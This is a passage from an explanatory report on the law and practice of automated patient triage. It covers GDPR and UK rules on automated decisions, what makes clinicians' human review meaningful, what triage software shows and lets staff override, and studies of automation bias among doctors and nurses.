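Legal authority is harder to establish in the EU than under the ICO's draft. The authorising law must include suitable measures to protect the person's rights, and a general power to run hospitals is unlikely to contain any. Article 9(2)(g) also requires a basis in EU or national law that is proportionate and includes specific safeguards. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice left the German court to check whether a national provision on credit scoring met the conditions for an authorising law. A hospital relying on a vague health statute could expect similar scrutiny.

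Whether a system may triage patients on its own therefore depends largely on the country. A member state could pass a law that allows software to assign ambulance categories but requires monitoring for errors and quick access to a clinician. A neighbouring state might have no such law, and Article 9(4) lets it add its own restrictions on health data. The same product could then be lawful in the first state but unlawful in the second unless patients explicitly consented.

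### Would the EU's planned reform change this?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, including the GDPR. It would replace the opening of Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with a list of the cases in which organisations may take such decisions. It would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

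The change would matter more to lenders than to hospitals. The Commission proposed to replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, so the restriction on health data in paragraph 4 would remain. The German practice would still need explicit consent or a substantial public interest, even under the looser contract test.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has since moved back towards the current wording. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The 21 May draft in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) restores the "right not to be subject" to such decisions but appears to keep the change on contracts. It moves the rule on special category data to a new paragraph 3, with the same two grounds.

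Another part of the package does concern health data, but it does not help with triage. It would create an exception for special category data that end up in an AI system by accident. In the May draft, the exception does not cover data that are necessary for the system's purpose or data that people enter in prompts. The woman's symptoms are necessary for triage, and she enters them herself. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the Council's final position, likewise describes an exception for special category data that remain in training data incidentally, which companies must delete if they find them.

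None of this is law yet, and the present Article 22 applies in full until the EU institutions agree on a final text. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and that position supersedes the May draft. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The Council and the European Parliament can negotiate a final text with the Commission only after Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Parliament seems unlikely to push for much looser rules. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint text from two of its committees in June as largely preserving the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions.

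## What makes human review of a triage outcome meaningful?

A practice that can't meet either condition for automated triage can have a person check each outcome instead. If that check counts as meaningful human involvement, the restriction on health data no longer applies. A token check does not lift the restriction, and may be worse than no check if staff become less careful because they think someone is reviewing the outcomes.

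Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it set a different test for the intelligence services in Part 5 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An override button would probably provide that opportunity even if nobody pressed it. Parliament did not use this wording for GP practices and hospitals, so their reviewers presumably have to do more than have the opportunity.

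Most of the detail on meaningful review comes from European regulators. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), often called WP251, set out the views of the EU's data-protection authorities on the original Article 22. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles without influencing the result. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

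The ICO also uses the phrase "token gesture", and its draft guidance expands the idea into five criteria. The Dutch authority wrote in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody had yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. The EDPS (2025), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of data, has a more demanding definition that requires involvement to improve the quality of the decisions. A nurse who reads everything carefully but makes the outcomes slightly worse might satisfy the ICO but not the EDPS. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight.

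### The five criteria in a practice and a hospital

The review has to come before the outcome takes effect, so a practice would have to hold its message to the woman with the aching jaw until someone had read her answers. An emergency department can do this more easily, because a nurse can confirm the urgency level before the patient joins the queue. But delaying advice to call 999 would be dangerous, so a sensible practice would send it at once and look for a legal condition that allows it to do so without prior review.

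The ICO lists the ability to influence the outcome separately from the discretion and authority to alter it. A receptionist may have permission to change "pharmacy" to "same-day appointment" but have little influence if the practice has no same-day appointments left. An emergency nurse may be able to change a patient's triage level on the screen but have a manager who expects her to follow the software. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a case in which advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often stopped them from intervening effectively.

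Reviewers also need enough training and suitable qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A medical degree doesn't cover all of that. A GP knows that a heart attack can cause jaw pain without chest pain, but may not know that the form shows no more questions about pain once a patient selects nausea, or that the software never uses the medical record. A receptionist could learn those facts in an afternoon but would still lack the GP's medical knowledge.

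Finally, the reviewer has to consider the relevant data. The ICO refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", whereas the Article 29 Working Party refers to all the relevant data. This difference could matter a lot in triage. If the software used only the woman's answers, a GP who rereads them has arguably done what the ICO asks. But her record shows diabetes and a history of smoking, which make a heart attack more likely. The ICO calls its criteria non-exhaustive, so it could still expect the GP to open the record. The emergency nurse has an advantage over the GP because she can look at the patient.

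### What does not count

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they miss some decisions. Suppose a GP reads one pharmacy outcome in twenty. She might discover that the software is missing heart attacks, but the other nineteen patients have still had a solely automated decision. As with rule-based software, the practice also cannot count the people who designed the system as human reviewers.

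Entering data doesn't count as meaningful review either, so a call handler has to do more than type in the answers and accept the ambulance category on the screen. She would need to be able to act on what she hears, for instance by passing a caller who sounds breathless to a clinician despite a low category. She would also have to consider on every call whether to do so. It's hard to say how much judgement would be enough, and the ICO gives no example from a call centre.

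Under Article 22A(2), anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling". Parliament can't have meant that profiling alone makes review meaningless, because nearly all automated triage involves profiling and a doctor's review would then almost never count. The word "extent" makes reliance on profiling a matter of degree. A GP who sees only "low urgency: pharmacy" and clicks to approve it has reached the decision almost entirely through profiling. If the GP reads the patient's own words and rings her, the software's prediction plays a much smaller part.

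The ICO's reason for the rule is that profiling is often complex, which makes its results hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. This is a bigger problem with a classifier than with a fixed series of questions. If the classifier gives a 2% probability of a heart problem, a nurse may have no steps to retrace. The practice would then need to strengthen the review in another way, such as by having the nurse assess the patient afresh.

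### Two reviewers who were not enough

Uber lost in court even though people were involved in its decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases brought by drivers against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, says that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they were to analyse other facts as well as the software's information. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which covers the earlier stage of the case, notes that the two employees had to agree.

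On paper, that is a better review than most triage outcomes are likely to get. The lower court had accepted it, but the appeal court overturned that finding, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. For three of the four drivers, the appeal court held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's complaint that the employees' "qualifications and level of knowledge" were unclear. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team contacted a suspended driver and talked to them before deciding, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before the deactivation,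 which made real human intervention plausible enough.

The ruling depended on what Uber could prove, so it doesn't imply that a GP has to interview every patient. Three of the drivers never had a chance to answer the accusation, whereas a patient has already described her symptoms on the form, so a GP who reads them has in a sense heard from her. But a practice that could show only a protocol and a list of approvals would be in much the same position as Uber. UK courts don't have to follow a Dutch ruling, though the ICO's criteria would probably lead them to ask similar questions.

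In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to disclose how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles in automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. He prefers the broader view that the Austrian authority took in 2020, because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. On the Dutch court's reading, a practice with just enough human review to keep a triage decision from being solely automated would not have to explain the software's logic to the patient under that right, even if the software did most of the assessment.

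The Dutch authority's 2026 fine on Uber is less informative about the quality of review, because the CNIL describes the deactivations as involving a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that drivers could dispute suspensions, as reported in Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). But a chance to dispute a suspension comes too late to count as human involvement in the decision to suspend. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

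An organisation can also believe that it has human review when its decisions are solely automated. In March 2026 the ICO published findings on automated recruitment, and Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes employers who made this mistake. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) reports that the evidence came from more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk to the ICO. That group is too small and self-selected to show how common the mistake is, and none of the evidence concerns health care. Still, employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than average. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

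Chambers and Partners tell employers either to accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards, or to make human involvement meaningful. A GP practice has less choice, because the restriction on health data applies if it accepts that its triage is automated.

### Thirty seconds per patient

If a practice receives 240 online requests in a morning and gives one GP two hours to check the software's outcomes, she has 30 seconds per request.

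The time limit doesn't affect the reviewer's authority or training. Her review comes in time only if the practice holds each outcome until she reaches it, which means the last patient waits two hours for anyone to look. She mostly can't give the relevant data enough attention. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she can read 120 words per patient, which might cover a short form but not a medical record, and she has no time left to think. The limit also reduces her influence over outcomes, because a five-minute phone call takes the time available for ten patients. If she calls twelve people, the other 228 get about 16 seconds each.

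The average makes the review look slightly more rushed than it is, because some requests need less time than others. If 120 of them are simple and take ten seconds each, the other 120 get 50 seconds each. An experienced doctor might well spot "58, nausea, aching jaw" in that time. The law sets no minimum time, and a quick decision can be a real one. But the practice could not credibly claim that she considers everything relevant for all 240 patients. Spending two minutes on each patient would take one GP eight hours, or four GPs two hours.

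The practice might instead show her only the cases the software flags as uncertain or risky. If it flags 24, she has five minutes for each, which is enough to open the record and often to make a call. Those patients get a meaningful review, but the other 216 get none. The woman with the aching jaw is probably among the 216, because software that mistakes her heart attack for a stomach bug is unlikely to flag her case. Flagging is more systematic than a spot check, but it still leaves some decisions unchecked, which is what the ICO objects to.

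Flagging doubtful cases might still prevent more harm than 240 hurried reviews, if the software identifies them reliably. The legal test doesn't take this into account because it applies to each patient's decision separately. A practice could come closer to meeting the test by choosing which cases to review according to how the outcome would affect the patient. Suppose that in 100 of the 240 cases the patient would be sent to a pharmacy, self-care or a routine appointment, and the rest are repeat prescriptions or same-day appointments. Reviewing only those 100 would give the GP 72 seconds for each and would include the woman's case, but it would miss a patient who needed an ambulance and was given a same-day appointment.

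### Who may review?

The ICO's criteria don't name a profession, so being a doctor is neither required nor sufficient. A receptionist can properly decide that a request for a sick note should go to the administrative team, but she is less able to review the woman's request because she may not know that jaw pain matters.

Some practices might let receptionists move patients up but not down. That could be enough authority for pharmacy outcomes, where the danger is under-triage, but receptionists would still need the competence to use it. A list of warning signs would help, though a receptionist who only matches words to a list is applying another fixed rule. A nurse with triage training seems a reasonable reviewer for most requests if she can reach a doctor when unsure. A GP has the broadest medical knowledge but is the most expensive reviewer, so practices end up allowing 30 seconds per patient.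 A nurse with three minutes may well review a request more meaningfully than a GP with 30 seconds.

Ministers can also make regulations under Article 22D(1) declaring that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in particular cases. They could require a clinician to review any outcome that sends a patient away from the practice, or declare a receptionist's approval sufficient. The ICO must also produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will probably follow the final guidance, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*.

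### Records that would prove it

The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. The Article 29 Working Party wanted them to record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks of a planned use of data. That assessment describes what should happen, as did Uber's protocols, which did not persuade the court.

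A practice would do better to keep a log for each patient, which could record what the software proposed, who reviewed it and in what role, whether the reviewer opened the medical record, what she decided, and when the patient received the message. The software can collect most of this automatically. Training records would address the court's complaint about qualifications, and override figures for each type of outcome would show whether reviewers ever change the software's proposals.

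Approvals are harder to document than overrides, because a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the GP thought about the case. A short note such as "vomiting since last night, grandson has the same, no other pain" would show that she had read the answers. If each note takes ten seconds, 240 of them take 40 minutes, a third of her two hours. The practice could ask for notes only on pharmacy and self-care outcomes, where a mistaken approval is most dangerous. The timestamps may also count against the practice, since forty approvals in one minute would be good evidence that nobody read the forms.

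## Can clinicians see the system's reasons and overrule it?

A log can show that a GP opened a case and approved it, but how well she could review it depends on what the software showed her and what it let her change. Suppliers often promise clinical oversight, but their public documents tend to describe booking in more detail than the reviewer's screen.

### What GP staff see

PATCHS is one of the better documented GP systems because the University of Manchester is studying it. *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024) describes its AI feature. When a practice turns the feature on, the software uses the patient's free text, request type, age and sex to predict whether the request is an emergency, urgent or routine. It gives emergencies a red flag and urgent requests an orange one, and moves both to the top of the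 practice's inbox. When staff open a request, the urgency level is already filled in. The protocol doesn't mention showing staff the reasons, so a GP who saw "routine" on the woman's request would have to work out why from her answers. Brown knows the product well but is not independent, because he is a shareholder in the company that developed PATCHS and its chief medical officer.

Accurx uses AI to ask patients follow-up questions. If a patient reports a rash without saying when it began, the software asks her, and the clinician receives her reply with the rest of the form, according to Accurx's *Smart Triage Questions*. This gives the clinician more facts for her own judgment, but it doesn't explain an urgency level.

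A Swedish triage system shows staff an urgency rating, possible diagnoses and the patient's own description. Larsson, Siira and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, interviewed 14 professionals who used it and found that they tended to rely more on the patient's free text than on the AI summary. One nurse always checked the suggestions against guidelines from an earlier triage job. The study is small, but their reliance on the patient's text is understandable, because a rating without reasons gives them little to check.

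A GP could tell from the complexity score in the University of Oxford trial that the woman has other health problems, but could not tell from a single number that one of them is diabetes.

Other suppliers publish less. *GP Triage* (2026), the service definition for an automated booking product of that name, calls its model "fully explainable", which could mean anything from a list of answers to a full trace of the calculation. The supplier offers its safety case and hazard log to purchasing organisations on request, which doesn't help patients or outside researchers. Rapid Health's service definition for Smart Triage does not describe the clinician's screen. BCS (2024), the professional body for computing, described Smart Triage as rule-based, with no machine learning, but Rapid Health now advertises "AI-enabled components". If the product is still entirely rule-based, it could show the exact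 rule behind each outcome.

### What emergency nurses see

TriageGO, an American system for emergency departments, gives nurses more information. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival. Levin works for Danaher, the parent company of Beckman Coulter, which markets the system.

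TriageGO estimates the patient's risk of critical care (which includes death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission to hospital. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent levels. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to recommend a level from 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommended level and a plain-language explanation within seconds, and may choose a different level.

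Clinicians need to know what the model predicts to interpret its explanation. For levels 3 to 5, the explanation concerns the chance of admission, which depends partly on what doctors at that hospital did with earlier patients. If they often sent women with jaw pain home, the model could treat jaw pain as a sign of low risk. The explanation would then describe the model's reasoning accurately, even though that reasoning was wrong.

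Software can also check the data entered instead of explaining its output. TechTarget reports that an emergency triage tool at UMass Memorial Health flags data-entry errors so that nurses can correct them. A nurse can easily act on a warning about an impossible pulse by taking the pulse again.

### What each kind of reason can show

| Display | How the software produces it | What a reviewer can check | What stays hidden |
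|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency level alone | A model or set of rules turns the answers into a label | Whether she would choose the same level | Why the software chose it |
| Patient's answers | The software passes on what the patient entered | Whether the answers fit the level | Which answers mattered, and anything the form didn't ask |
| Rule that fired | The software records the path through its questions | Whether the rule is sound and the answers are correct | Facts that the rule ignores |
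| Risk score with contributing factors | A further calculation divides the score among the inputs | Whether each factor moved the score in a sensible direction | Facts that the model doesn't use |
| Written rationale | A language model generates it as text | Whether the argument makes medical sense | Whether that argument produced the outcome |

Contributing factors are the hardest of these to interpret without an example. Suppose the woman's practice uses a classifier that estimates the chance of a heart problem and offers a same-day appointment at 5% or above. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only two of her answers matter. The numbers are invented.

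| Answers used | Estimated chance of a heart problem |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3% |
| Nausea only | 1% |
| Jaw pain only | 7% |
| Both | 3% |

TriageGO divides each score among the answers that produced it using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. The method adds the answers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes to the score.

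If nausea is added first, it lowers the estimate for the woman from 3% to 1%, and jaw pain then raises it by two points. If jaw pain is added first, it raises the estimate from 3% to 7%, and nausea then lowers it by four points. On average, jaw pain adds three points and nausea subtracts three. The two cancel out, so the estimate stays at 3% and the software sends her to a pharmacy.

A GP could quickly find the mistake from those two figures, but not from the word "routine" alone. The classifier counted nausea as a sign of lower risk, presumably because most patients with nausea have stomach bugs. But a heart attack can cause both nausea and jaw pain, so the combination should make her more worried about this patient.

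The figures can also mislead her. "Nausea: minus three" seems to mean that the estimate would be 6% without the nausea, but the table gives 7%, because a Shapley value is an average over different orders. Diabetes and smoking don't appear because this classifier never uses the medical record, but a hurried GP might assume they made no difference. Real systems also have more inputs, such as TriageGO's ten or so, which allow about a thousand combinations. Software often approximates the values instead of calculating every one.

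### Is the stated reason the real one?

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual reason for the output. The trace of a fixed rule is faithful by design. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, which compares ChatGPT and Gemini with NHS 111's online checker, reports that the NHS checker under-triaged acute angle closure glaucoma, an eye emergency, by recommending a call with a nurse. The checker's developers could find the step responsible by following its trace.

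Shapley values are faithful in a narrower sense, because they come from the model's own estimates and describe how its score responds to each input, though only on average. Software that turns them into sentences may omit the sizes of the effects or the smaller effects themselves.

A language model's rationale has no such built-in connection to the outcome. The model generates the explanation as it generates any other text, so the explanation can be medically sound without being the cause of the advice. In the same comparison, both language models over-triaged a patient with a kidney infection. ChatGPT cited possible warning signs of serious infection, and Gemini cited possible kidney damage or sepsis. Those dangers are real, but general-purpose models also tend to be cautious and could have sent the patient to hospital whatever the details. The rationales don't show whether the advice came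 from the dangers they cite or from this general caution.

A tester can check a model's stated reasons by changing the details of a case and running the model again. Suppose a language model sends the woman to a pharmacy "because she has nausea and no chest pain". The tester removes the nausea and runs the case 20 times, since answers can vary between runs. If the model still chooses a pharmacy every time, nausea probably wasn't decisive, although the lack of chest pain might have been enough alone. The tester could then change her age from 58 to 28. If the advice changes, age mattered even though the rationale didn't mention it.

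A GP with 30 seconds per patient can't run these tests, so the supplier or the health service would have to run them before clinicians rely on the rationales. Until then, showing only an urgency level might be safer than adding a fluent rationale, which could persuade a tired reviewer to agree. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether rationales have this effect in practice.

### Who can change the urgency level?

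In PATCHS, staff can raise or lower the urgency level that the software fills in. Receptionists typically review requests first, so the person deciding whether to change a "routine" level may have no clinical training. Staff accept the level by leaving it alone, which makes it easier to agree with the software than to disagree. Klinik Healthcare Solutions' *Klinik Access Service Definition* (2026) describes roles and permissions that the company sets up with each buyer, so a receptionist's powers could differ between two practices using the same product. In emergency departments, electronic triage systems typically let nurses adjust the computer's rating, according to Physician's Weekly.

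Software can also overrule the clinician. Evergreen Life's *Flag the level of urgency* explains that if a blood pressure reading triggers an emergency flag after a clinician has flagged a request as urgent, the emergency flag replaces hers. This makes sense when the reading is new information, but it is less helpful if she lowered the flag because she knows the patient's blood pressure is always high. A better design might keep both flags visible and alert her to the conflict.

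If receptionists can raise the urgency but not lower it, cautious receptionists may fill the urgent list, and patients who really are urgent then wait longer.

Practices also have to decide whether staff must give a reason for an override. Brown and colleagues list the data that PATCHS will supply to their study, including the software's prediction, the staff decision and the role of the person who made it, but not the reason for a change. Reasons would be useful because a GP may change "same day" to "routine" either because the software was wrong or because the practice has no appointments left, and only the first case is evidence about the software.

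If staff have to type an explanation whenever they disagree with the system, agreeing becomes the quickest way to clear the inbox. A short menu of reasons would reduce this burden, and could include "risk factor in the record", "patient sounds worse than the form suggests" and "no appointment available".

### Reaching a patient after the outcome

Once the outcome has taken effect, a clinician who overrules it may need to do more than change a level on a screen. If the software has booked the woman for Thursday, someone has to find an earlier appointment, cancel the old one and make sure she knows. If it has sent her to a pharmacy, someone has to phone her, and she may not answer.

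*GP Triage* describes a dashboard on which clinicians can reassign or escalate cases. Escalation might bring the woman's request to the duty doctor, but it helps her only if somebody then reaches her. Rapid Health's service definition does not explain how staff would recall a patient or reverse a booking. Before buying such a product, a practice should find out whether an override automatically cancels the booking and alerts the patient, and whether staff get a warning if the alert goes unread.

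Hospitals face a similar problem when a kiosk redirects a patient to a pharmacy service or an urgent treatment centre, as NHS Digital's *Urgent care self service product* can. Once the patient has left, a nurse who disagrees with the outcome needs a reason to call and a phone number.

### What happens to the overrides?

A supplier could use logged overrides to find where its software goes wrong. Under the Manchester protocol, the supplier's clinical safety team investigates emergencies that the software rated as routine, which is a good use of overrides. But the team can find these cases only if staff corrected the urgency level or reported an incident.

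The same problem affects the study's accuracy figures. There is no gold standard for the correct urgency level, so Brown and colleagues count a prediction as correct if staff leave it unchanged. This inflates the software's detection rate when staff overlook urgent requests that it missed. Suppose 40 requests are truly urgent, the software flags 30 of them, and staff catch four of the other ten. The recorded detection rate would be 30 out of 34, or 88%, although the true rate is 75%. If staff caught none of the ten, the recorded rate would be 100%.

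The study will partly address this by also obtaining predictions for practices that don't use the AI feature and comparing them with decisions by staff who never saw the predictions. Those staff make mistakes too, but the software can't have influenced their decisions.

Overrides may also affect future versions. The University of Manchester's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* describes a four-year project to build new PATCHS models using data from practices with the AI turned on and practices with it turned off. If the developers treat a level that staff left unchanged as the right answer, a new model could learn the old one's mistakes. They could reduce this risk by training only on decisions that staff made without seeing a prediction, or by having clinicians relabel a sample.

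### Outcomes that never reach a queue

Clinicians can't overrule an outcome that nobody asks them to look at. If PATCHS rates the woman's request as routine, it may show her self-help advice from the NHS website. If she accepts the advice and cancels, her request goes to a separate folder of cancelled requests and never enters the practice's inbox. Staff can open the folder "if they wish", read everything she wrote, and have the authority to act on it, but nothing prompts them to look. The study's main analysis assumes that patients who cancel after receiving such advice have sought care elsewhere without delay, and a further analysis leaves them out.

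This is hard to reconcile with current advertising for PATCHS. OneAdvanced, which sells the system, promises on its product page, *GP Triage*, that it ensures every request "is clinically reviewed". The design may have changed since the 2024 protocol, or the company may not count cancelled requests.

Direct booking creates the same gap on a larger scale. With Smart Triage, the clinical team receives a request if no appointment is available or if the request needs further review, according to GP at Hand's *What is Rapid Health Smart Triage and how does it work?* Health Tech World's *Practice provides a step-change improvement to patient access with Rapid Health* reports that patients at a practice in Sutton Coldfield booked 82% of Smart Triage appointments straight after the online assessment. Another practice's *Rapid Health FAQ’s* says the clinician will have the patient's answers before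 the appointment. That could help if the GP reads them several days early, but not if the GP opens them as the patient walks in, or if the patient is sent to a pharmacy and has no appointment.

Some designs involve a person before the outcome is decided. Under the "total triage" model in the *Paco GP FAQ Directory* (2025), requests go to staff rather than directly into appointment books. For emergency departments, *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* recommends keeping two steps separate, collecting the patient's story and choosing the urgency level, with licensed staff having final authority over the second.

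Clinicians need a queue of cases to review, even if a dashboard displays every request. *GP Triage* keeps all requests visible to the practice but is marketed as sparing clinicians from triaging them. If the duty doctor's task list included every patient sent to a pharmacy that morning, she would come to the woman's name. On a dashboard of 240 requests, with the woman's already marked complete, the doctor would have to look for it.

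## Does human review catch wrong triage outcomes?

Even if the duty doctor finds the woman's name on the dashboard and opens her request, oversight helps her only if the doctor disagrees with the pharmacy outcome. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. But a reviewer can also reject a correct outcome.

### Emergency nurses who see a recommended level

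Taylor and colleagues studied about 175,000 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. They compared the six months before and the six months after nurses began using TriageGO, which recommends an urgency level and shows reasons for it. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news account of the study, reports that nurses with the tool were better at identifying patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. The share of visits that nurses assigned to the two least urgent levels also rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, according to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*.

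The most useful result for oversight is that the nurses who agreed with the software most often generally did better than the software alone, while those who agreed least always did worse. When the high-agreement nurses overrode the software, they were presumably right more often than not. The nurses who overrode it often seem to have made its outcomes worse.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses who agreed with the software most often may have been better clinicians who could tell when to trust it, so a hospital shouldn't conclude that its nurses ought to agree more. The researchers were also evaluating a tool they had created, and their before-and-after comparison could reflect changes in staffing or season. They didn't follow patients after the emergency department, so a patient who was given a low urgency level, went home and had a heart attack the next day would not have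 counted as a miss.

### How often staff overrule the software

At another large emergency department, nurses changed 8.5% of 229,744 urgency levels that a computer generated using the Canadian Triage Acuity Scale. Physician's Weekly reports that they mostly raised the urgency. Their changes look sensible because, among the visits they re-rated, patients they put in the two least urgent levels had fewer deaths, intensive-care consultations and hospital admissions than patients the computer had put there. But this comparison leaves out the roughly 210,000 levels that nobody changed, some of which were probably wrong too.

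Doctors overruled software far more often on an American phone line, where nurses follow a standard algorithm and can ask an emergency doctor for a second opinion. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15,196 of these second opinions. The doctors agreed with the software in 56% of cases, chose a less urgent option in 34% and a more urgent one in 10%. They usually decided without speaking to the patient.

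The difference between 8.5% and 44% is probably due more to the cases than to the reviewers. The phone line takes more than 400,000 calls a year, and nurses consulted a doctor about only a small fraction of them, mostly calls that the software had rated as needing immediate care. The software's questions are deliberately cautious, so doctors had a lot of over-triage to correct. They also had to raise the urgency of some calls only because the clinic would be closed by the time the patient needed it.

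Patient outcomes are more informative than the override rate. Of the 1,517 patients whose urgency the doctors raised, about 100 (roughly 7%) went to an emergency department within 72 hours and then needed admission, observation or transfer. So did about 130 (roughly 2.5%) of the 5,164 whose urgency the doctors lowered. This suggests the doctors were generally choosing the right patients to raise or lower. But because they lowered far more cases than they raised, most of these sicker patients were in the lowered group. Not all 130 were necessarily mistakes, since some patients may have become worse after the call. Fogelson and colleagues didn't count deaths or missed diagnoses, so the doctors' changes could have been safer or more dangerous than these figures suggest.

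Nurses and software can disagree about ordinary cases as well. Omaolo, a Finnish symptom checker, gave the same urgency level as a nurse in only 53.7% of 877 real cases, according to *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment*. By comparison, it seems surprising that the emergency nurses left 91.5% of the computer's levels unchanged. Seeing the computer's level on the screen may have influenced them, though the tools and patients differ too much to be sure.

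Comparable figures for GPs who review AI-ranked requests don't seem to exist yet, though the University of Manchester's study of PATCHS should eventually provide some. In the Swedish interviews, Larsson and colleagues found that staff often only glanced at the software's report, and one GP said of its suggested diagnoses, "I don't rely on it". That skepticism protects patients when the software suggests a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't help those the software has put in the wrong place in the queue.

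### Experiments with planted errors

Studies of automated triage in real use rarely show how many mistakes reviewers catch, because nobody knows the correct outcome for every patient. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting known mistakes into the cases under review.

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations available to half the doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. They named the right diagnosis as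 their top choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

Those averages cover all six cases, but the flawed set of advice contained errors in only three. If it did no harm in the other three, the gap of about 14 points in top-choice diagnoses came entirely from the cases with errors, where it would have been about 29 points. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

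Triage is easier than the trial's task in one way, because the GP only needs to suspect something serious enough for a phone call, not diagnose the woman's heart attack. But the doctors in the trial had twelve and a half minutes per case, while the GP checking a morning's requests has 30 seconds for each. The trial's cases were also fictional, so the doctors may have been less careful than with real patients. The trial is good evidence that doctors can follow wrong advice, but its percentages don't apply to a GP reviewing triage requests.

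A small experiment in breast screening tested more directly what happens when an automated system fails to flag a problem, as in the woman's case. Ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, Sánchez reports. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, and an X-ray is very different from an online form. Still, "routine" beside the woman's name might reassure a GP much as an unmarked X-ray reassured those readers.

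In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers told some doctors that a piece of wrong advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. A hurried reviewer might therefore be no more critical of a senior colleague's note than of the software's advice.

### Do explanations protect the reviewer?

Showing reviewers the reasons for an AI recommendation may not help them find mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians on written cases in a 2023 experiment published in the medical journal JAMA. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the clinicians became less accurate when an AI model gave them systematically biased recommendations, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased doctors' agreement with the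 diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

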